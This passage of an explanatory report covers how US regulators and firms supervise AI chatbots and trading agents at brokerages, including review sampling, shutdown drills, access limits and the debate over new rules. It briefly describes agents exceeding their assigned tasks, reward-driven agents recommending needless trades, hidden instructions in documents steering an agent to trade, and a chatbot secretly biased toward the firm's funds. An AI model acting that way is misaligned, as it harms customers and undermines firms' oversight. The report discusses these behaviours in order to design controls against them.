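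Finding no faults in a sample of answers, like passing a set of tests, does not show that a system has no faults. If reviewers read 3,000 random answers and find no faults, the firm can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 0.1%, or up to 1,000 faults per million answers. This assumes that the reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only 70%, the limit rises to about 0.14%, or roughly 1,400 per million.

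Reading only the conversations that a guardrail model flags saves time, but the firm won't find the violations the model misses. At the invented brokerage, the 25 missed violations would be among 48,535 unflagged conversations. A reviewer would have to read about 1,900 of those on average to find one, which takes roughly 97 hours. The firm should still read some of them, because it has no other direct way to check how the guardrail performs with real customers.

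A firm can use its reviewers better by having them read more of the risky conversations. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 daily conversations are about moving retirement savings. A random sample of 500 would include about ten of them. If reviewers instead read 250 of those 1,000 and 250 of the other 49,000, they would be much more likely to find the mistakes that could cost customers most.

To estimate the overall fault rate, the firm then has to weight each group's rate by the number of conversations in that group. Suppose the reviewers find five faults in the 250 retirement conversations they sample and one in the 250 others. That implies about 20 faults a day among all the retirement conversations and about 196 among the rest, for an estimated total of 216 a day, or 0.43%. Dividing the six faults by the 500 conversations reviewed would give 1.2%, which is too high because retirement conversations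 are overrepresented in the sample. The 0.43% estimate is still rough, because most of it comes from a single fault.

### Disclosure

A notice can tell the customer that she is dealing with AI, that its answers may be wrong, or that the firm earns money from a product. A firm can easily prove that it displayed the notice, but it's much harder to prove that the notice helped. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference to how well its chatbot steered people into the worse fund.

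A specific warning may be more useful than a general one. The 61-year-old cannot act on "AI can make mistakes" as she could on "this answer does not take account of your debts", which identifies what is missing. But a brokerage that knows an answer ignores her debts should ask about them before it recommends anything. Disclosure is still a legal duty in many cases, and it can help a customer who reads it.

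### A way to shut the system down

If the chatbot starts giving bad advice, someone at the firm has to be able to switch it off or replace it with an older version or a human adviser. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, includes this in its general AI risk management framework. According to myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, which reproduces the text, firms should have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that don't perform as intended, and should assign responsibility for doing so.

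On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes. The slow shutdown contributed to a loss of more than $460 million, and in 2013 the firm paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule. The software used fixed code rather than a language model, but a faulty AI agent would also send more orders with every minute that a firm delayed shutting it down.

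Firms can test the shutdown with a drill, timing how long it takes from the first report of a fault until no customer can reach the chatbot. Detecting the fault usually takes longer. If an update makes 1% of conversations at the invented brokerage break a rule, and reviewers read 50 random ones a day, they will take two and a half days on average to find the first. By then, more than 1,200 customers will have received a bad answer. One bad answer may not persuade a manager to switch off a popular service, so the firm should decide in advance how many will trigger a shutdown.

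### AI agents and discretionary trading

An AI agent can place a mistaken trade before anyone has read its reasoning. A broker-dealer or employee who decides what to trade without asking the customer each time is exercising discretion over her account. FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* allows this only if the customer has given prior written authority to "a stated individual or individuals" and the firm has accepted the account in writing. The rule also forbids trading that is excessive for the customer's finances and the nature of the account.

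A language model is not an individual, so a brokerage that runs its own trading agent would probably have to name an employee, who would then be responsible for trades she never sees. Like the earlier version FINRA describes, the current rule requires a manager to approve every discretionary order promptly in writing and review the accounts at frequent intervals. If an agent places five orders a day for each of 10,000 customers, and a manager spends ten seconds on each order, approving them would take about 139 hours a day.

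Whether Rule 3260 applies depends on who has discretion over the trade. A Robinhood customer who orders $200 of Ford stock keeps that discretion, but one who tells her AI agent to look for opportunities overnight gives it up. Robinhood could argue that the second customer has delegated her decisions to a tool she chose and instructed, not to the brokerage. That argument is stronger if she built the agent elsewhere and connected it to her account than if the brokerage hosts it. If a firm is only an investment adviser, its fiduciary duty governs such trades instead.

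### Checks on every order

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to broker-dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. As adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), it requires controls that stop orders that appear erroneous or don't meet pre-order requirements. Broker-dealers must also restrict access to authorised persons and ensure that the staff who monitor trading receive immediate reports of completed trades. They must generally keep direct and exclusive control of these safeguards.

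A firm can buy the software for these checks from a vendor, but the SEC's staff expect it to investigate how the software works and not rely only on what the vendor says, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports that examiners have found firms that did not understand their vendors' controls or that let a trading platform set their financial limits. A brokerage would repeat the second mistake if it let the vendor of its AI agent decide how much the agent could trade.

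These checks work well against some of an agent's mistakes because ordinary software applies them to every order, whatever the model writes. They would stop an agent that tried to buy $24 million of a fund for the 61-year-old instead of $240,000. They wouldn't necessarily stop it from putting all $240,000 into an exchange-traded growth fund, because the order is within her means and contains no obvious error. A brokerage that wants to prevent this needs a separate limit, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent puts more than 20% of a retirement account into one fund.

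### What FINRA has said about agents

FINRA published its first detailed observations on agents on January 27, 2026 (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026). In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert described six types that firms were beginning to explore: agents that converse with users, write software, detect fraud, carry out routine office work, monitor trading for signs of misconduct, or place trades.

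Ruppert warned that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may also be less transparent and predictable than firms assume in their supervision. Even without a written rule, a human broker might hesitate if a customer near retirement suddenly wanted to sell everything, but an agent may simply carry out the instruction.

Ruppert also listed the risk that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors. For example, an agent trained to increase the number of trades might recommend trades that customers didn't need. His post creates no new requirements.

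FINRA was more specific in its 2027 oversight report, published on December 7, 2026. Almazora reports that FINRA sees agents as a new source of risk because they may go beyond their assigned task and build further mistakes on a hallucination. If an agent takes ten steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and a mistake in any of them spoils the result, it gets the whole task right only 82% of the time.

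According to Almazora, FINRA's suggested practices include:

- **Narrow access:** the agent can use only the systems it needs. An agent that summarises a customer's portfolio can read her balances but has no way to change her address.
- **No reach into sensitive systems:** the agent cannot trade, make payments or modify accounts.
- **Activity logs:** the firm keeps a detailed record of what the agent did.
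- **Shutdown authority:** someone clearly has the power to stop it.

The first two controls are the easiest to prove. A firm can try to place an order with the agent's login and confirm that the system refuses it. That protection holds even if a customer or a hidden instruction in a document gets the agent to try, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Logs don't prevent anything by themselves, but without them the firm may not be able to work out why an agent acted as it did or which customers it affected.

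The suggestion to keep agents out of trading systems conflicts with products such as Robinhood Agents, whose purpose is to trade. The practices are suggestions, so offering such a product doesn't by itself break a rule. But a brokerage that ignores this suggestion should be able to explain what protects customers instead. Robinhood's separate trading accounts and caps on trade size are good examples, because software can enforce both. The setting that makes the agent ask the customer before each trade is weaker evidence of safety, since a customer who gets 30 requests a day may approve them carelessly.

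### What the Treasury's framework adds

On February 19, 2026, the US Treasury released a framework for managing AI risk in financial services and a glossary of AI terms. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes the framework as an adaptation of NIST's general framework. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, and the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry coalition, publishes it. The framework is voluntary (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026) and is meant for suppliers as well as banks, insurers and investment firms.

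The framework's main contribution is the detail in its 230 control objectives, each a policy, process or step that reduces an AI risk. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) explains that a reference guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, or 1,150 controls and 920 examples in all. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, the objectives cover testing for bias, changes in a model's performance, access by people and software, and firms' rights to audit their suppliers. This detail could help a brokerage that has to turn FINRA's short list of suggestions into written procedures.

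A firm first answers a questionnaire about its use of AI, and its answers place it in one of four stages. Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* lists 21, 126, 193 and 230 objectives for the four stages, respectively. KPMG describes the second stage as being for firms whose AI doesn't face customers or handle sensitive data. A two-person brokerage that launches a customer chatbot would therefore probably be in the third stage, with 193 objectives to consider. Few firms of that size could work through them all properly, so a small firm would be wise to start with those that concern advice to customers.

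Lowenstein Sandler predicts that examiners will use the framework as a checklist, asking who owns each control, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* says only that such guidance may become a standard for judging firms. Lowenstein Sandler and Taft are law firms that advise on compliance, and KPMG, which contributed to the framework, sells help with applying it, so all three benefit if clients take it seriously. The SEC and FINRA, not the Treasury, examine broker-dealers and investment advisers.

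None of these firms describes a pass mark, such as the share of unsuitable answers that a guardrail model must catch. KPMG cautions that the sample controls and evidence don't guarantee that a firm meets its regulatory requirements. A brokerage could therefore collect every document on the list and still not know how many bad answers its reviewers miss.

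## Are the existing rules enough?

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins thinks the existing rules are enough, because a firm is responsible for what it tells customers, whatever tool it uses. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025, and several House Democrats have argued that AI creates risks the current rules don't adequately address. The SEC's investment management director, Brian Daly, and parts of the industry want to relax some rules so that AI can help more people. There is little evidence on the questions they disagree about.

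### The rule the SEC proposed and withdrew

On July 26, 2023, the SEC voted 3 to 2 to propose special rules for technology that predicts or steers investors' behaviour, with Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissenting, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Proposes New Rules With Heightened Conflict of Interest Standards* (2023). Gensler explained the proposal in the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*. A firm that used such technology to interact with investors would have had to:

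1. look for conflicts of interest in the way it used the technology
2. identify any that put its own interests ahead of investors'
3. eliminate those conflicts or neutralise their effects
4. keep records showing that it had done so

Chief Investment Officer's *SEC Proposes New Conflict of Interest Regime for Predictive Technology* pointed out that disclosing a conflict of interest would not have been enough under the SEC's proposed rule.

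Suppose a brokerage gives its chatbot hidden instructions to favour the brokerage's own funds. Today the brokerage can disclose the conflict and argue that each recommendation was defensible anyway. Under the proposal, it would have to find out whether the instructions biased the answers in its favour and, if so, remove the bias.

The proposal would have done much less about a chatbot that invents a fee or fails to ask about debts, because neither mistake necessarily involves the firm's interests. The older rules would still have had to cover most of the failures that researchers have since found in language models.

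In *Through the Looking Glass*, Peirce (2023) called the SEC's attitude to technology "not neutral, but hostile". She accused the agency of losing faith in disclosure and in investors' ability to think for themselves. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. Peirce's faith in disclosure looks optimistic given Greubel and colleagues' experiment, but the trade group's complaint about breadth doesn't depend on whether disclosure works.

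The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. According to its *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), it does not intend to adopt any of them and would have to issue a new proposal if it later decided to pursue such a rule.

### The case for leaving the rules alone

In a speech on March 4, 2026, SEC Chair Atkins said that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium" (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*). He also said that prescriptive mandates are not the answer to every new technology, though he was talking about what public companies disclose. Two months later, he called it a mistake to treat AI as a break with history that needs an entirely new regime. He said that the telegraph and the ticker tape had each seemed to demand new safeguards in their time. He promised that the SEC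 would not dictate which models firms use.

There are good reasons to rely on the existing rules. The care obligation already covers a chatbot that recommends a growth fund without asking about debts, although the SEC didn't have chatbots in mind when it wrote the obligation. Detailed rules also become outdated, as the record-keeping rule's reference to microfilm shows. Peirce (2025) asked how the SEC could keep any guidance on AI from quickly going out of date, and how it could avoid basing its rules on the worst cases of misuse.

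Atkins's principle is that firms are responsible for the tools they deploy. It works well when a brokerage builds or rents a chatbot. elmerdata.ai argues that it may fail when a customer connects an outside company's agent to her brokerage account, because it is unclear who deployed the agent. The brokerage supplied the account, the AI company supplied the model, and the customer connected them, so each can say the other two are responsible.

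### The case for new rules

Foster, Sherman and their colleagues worry mainly about that arrangement in their June 2026 letter. They note that some brokerages state in their disclosures that they do not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents their customers connect. Their 13 questions include whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the brokerage's duties, and whether an AI developer is liable for the trades its agent makes. They urge the SEC to revisit the issues in the 2023 proposal and ask whether Congress needs to legislate.

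The letter also says that models' output can be unpredictable and hard to reproduce or audit. Human review can't fully compensate for this at a large brokerage. But a firm can already use testing and fixed limits under the existing rules, so the difficulty of human review is only a partial argument for new rules.

Herding is a better argument. If many agents learned from similar data, they may react to the same news in the same way. Suppose 100,000 customers at 20 brokerages use agents built on one model, and each agent sells $5,000 of the same fund on the same morning. The sales would total $500 million, but each brokerage would see only $25 million of them, and each sale might be suitable for the customer who made it. A brokerage's duty to supervise its own business doesn't cover a problem that appears only across brokerages. The letter raises herding as a possibility and gives no example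 of AI agents causing it.

Foster and Sherman say that generative AI may help investors make better decisions. As Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* points out, their letter is a request for information rather than a call for a ban. They do not propose the text of a rule.

### The case for looser rules

The cheapest comprehensive financial planning by a human would cost a person with $20,000 in savings an eighth of that amount every year. Most people in that position would get no advice if they couldn't get it from software. Choukhmane and colleagues' simulations suggest that following a model's advice would leave most people better off than they are on their own, so a rule that keeps such advice from them has a downside, even if nobody complains.

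Atkins made a version of this argument in May, when he said AI could extend sophisticated financial tools to investors who previously lacked them. The Insured Retirement Institute welcomed the withdrawal of the 2023 proposal partly because it wanted regulation that didn't stifle "access, innovation, or product choice". Its members sell retirement products, so they also gain from wider access. In Britain, regulated firms complained to the Mills Review that they couldn't offer the kind of help that general-purpose chatbots give freely.

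Daly has gone furthest in describing what a relaxed approach might allow. On February 3, 2026, he told a meeting of the fund industry's trade association that e-mailing investors PDFs was "just digitizing paper". According to Simpson Thacher's *Daly Discusses the Future of E-Delivery* (2026), he suggested that a fund could offer an AI agent, trained on the fund's documents, to answer basic questions about fees, conflicts of interest, withdrawals and how the fund compares with its benchmark.

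Daly said that worries about liability were slowing the use of AI in investment management but "should not be insurmountable", according to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026). He left open how firms would supervise AI agents, how the rules would classify them, and who would be responsible for a wrong answer, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026). Proskauer's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation-Forward Agenda* describes a December 2025 speech in which he raised much the same questions.

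His example is also easy, because a firm can check an answer about a fund's fee against the fund's documents. Those documents aren't enough to check advice about whether the 61-year-old should move her retirement savings.

Daly invited firms to propose pilot programmes or ask for no-action letters, in which SEC staff say they won't recommend enforcement against a firm that does what it has described. A firm could learn from such a letter how much checking would satisfy the staff. Foster and Sherman asked the SEC whether it had given any brokerage or AI developer such relief before agents began trading for customers, and elmerdata.ai had found no public answer by mid-August.

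Senators of both parties introduced the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act in July 2025. The bill would have the SEC and other financial regulators set up labs where firms could test AI projects under an alternative compliance plan.

Daly's later remarks were narrower. On July 28 he discussed a proposed rule that would let firms deliver required documents electronically by default. He hoped it would encourage personalised or AI-assisted delivery, according to Debevoise's *Director Daly's Remarks Highlight Division of Investment Management Priorities* (2026).

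In January an SEC official encouraged advisers to use AI when deciding how to vote clients' shares, but said models that can carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgement (Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026)).

The present rules already allow cheap advice from a model, which weakens the argument for loosening them. Origin sells such advice as a registered adviser with a full fiduciary duty. To show that the rules keep these services from poorer customers, a firm would have to show how much compliance adds to the price. If a service costs $100 a year and compliance accounts for $10, abolishing every rule would lower the price to $90, and few more people could afford it. If compliance accounts for $60, the argument for looser rules is much stronger.

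Which rules a regulator loosens also matters. FINRA's proposal to drop mandatory approval of retail communications would change a procedure but not the duty of care. Letting a chatbot recommend funds without asking about a customer's debts would lower the cost of advice by reducing its quality.

### Do firms know what is expected of them?

Most duties in this area require a "reasonable" system or basis. Atkins and Peirce value that flexibility, but a compliance officer may like it less when she has to decide whether to read 50 or 500 conversations a week.

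Firms know that regulators are interested in AI. The share of firms naming it as their top compliance concern rose by 28 percentage points in a year (Almazora, 2026, *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers*). In the same survey, about 72% had increased their compliance testing of AI (Randall, 2026, *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask*). But few firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI, according to *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026). These findings don't show whether the standard is too vague to turn into a policy or firms just haven't written one yet.

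A remark in Randall's article suggests that vagueness is part of the problem. Leila Shaver, who founded a law firm for advisers, told InvestmentNews that the SEC had already said "anything you create with AI needs to be reviewed by a human being". No SEC rule for advisers contains such a broad requirement. An official may have said something like it informally, but a small adviser who took the remark literally would give up on a customer-facing chatbot.

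Vendors have started to fill the gap. Randall describes a checklist of nine questions for firms to ask about an AI tool, written by DeepVest, which sells an AI platform to advisers. The questions include whether the tool gives the same answer to the same question in different sessions and whether anyone discloses its error rate. These are sensible questions, but the checklist sets no passing standard, and examiners don't have to accept the answers.

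To help settle whether the existing rules are enough, FINRA or the SEC could write descriptions of 20 chatbots with different amounts of testing, sampling and human review, and ask 50 examiners and 50 compliance officers separately which ones were reasonably designed. If nearly all of them agreed on 18 of the 20, firms would have adequate notice. If they split evenly on ten, a firm could try in good faith to comply and still not know whether it would pass.

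### Does the threat of punishment deter?

The case for general duties depends on firms expecting to pay when they break them. Suppose a brokerage earns an extra amount *G* by secretly steering customers into its own funds, and that the chance of getting caught is *q*. If it gets caught, it repays *G* and also pays a fine *F*. Steering is unprofitable on average only if

$$q(G + F) > G, \quad\text{or}\quad F > \frac{1-q}{q}\,G$$

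If a brokerage charges 1,000 customers with $240,000 each an extra 0.7% a year in fees, it gains $1.68 million a year. If it has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, an invented figure, the fine has to exceed about $5 million to wipe out one year's expected profit. Ally paid $500,000 in its case over an undisclosed conflict. This calculation leaves out bad publicity, legal bills and damage to managers' careers, any of which might worry a brokerage more than the fine.

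The SEC's recent enforcement figures are mixed. It brought 583 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Civil penalties fell from $2.1 billion in 2024 to $343 million in 2026. Actions against advisers and their representatives fell from over 130 in fiscal 2024 to over 90 in 2025, though Sidley's *2025 Fiscal Year in Review* (2025) attributes some of that drop to the change of administration. But the SEC returned $731 million to harmed investors in 2026, nearly three times the 2025 amount.

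WilmerHale reports that the SEC's leaders reject the number of cases as a measure of success. The firm also expects the SEC's own use of AI to help the agency spot anomalies earlier. If that raised the chance of catching the brokerage from one in four to one in two, the fine needed to deter it would fall from about $5 million to $1.68 million. The SEC could therefore bring fewer cases and still deter violations if it got better at finding the right cases.

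Daly's complaint that liability slows the adoption of AI is some evidence that firms take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that liability improves the advice from firms that launch chatbots anyway. A fine can deter a deliberate instruction more easily than a hallucination, which nobody chose and which a fine can, at best, give the firm a reason to test for more.

Researchers could measure the effect of enforcement by asking many firms' chatbots the same questions every month. When the SEC or FINRA brings its first case over a language model's advice, the researchers could check whether the rate of unsuitable answers falls at other registered firms, and compare it with the rate for chatbots outside the regulators' jurisdiction.

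### Do customers leave supervised firms for chatbots?

Stricter rules for registered firms could backfire if they made those firms' services slower or more expensive and sent customers to ChatGPT instead. Looser rules might bring some of those customers back. Both effects depend on how readily people switch.

Few people in Britain receive traditional financial advice, so most British chatbot users probably weren't receiving it before. The large number of people who ask ChatGPT about money is therefore not evidence that they left an adviser.

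Brokerages have still responded quickly. In 2026, according to Finder, Public began rolling out AI agents on March 31, Robinhood launched its first version on May 27, Coinbase followed on June 11, and SoFi launched its service in late June. They may have feared losing customers or seen a way to get more trades.

Customers may not have to choose between a chatbot and a brokerage. The 61-year-old could ask ChatGPT whether to buy a growth fund and then place the order with her brokerage. The brokerage would keep her account and her trade, but no supervised firm would have advised her. Counting closed accounts would not detect this.

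A survey that followed the same people for several years could show how many leave a paid adviser for a chatbot. It would record who paid for advice before they started using a chatbot, who then stopped, and what the others would have done without it. Competition from chatbots would be a poor reason to loosen the rules if 30 out of 1,000 new users had dropped an adviser, but a serious one if 400 had and their advisers had been giving them better answers than the chatbot.

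Britain may allow a more direct test of looser rules. Researchers could compare savers whose pension providers offer targeted support with similar savers whose providers don't, and see which group asks chatbots for help more often.
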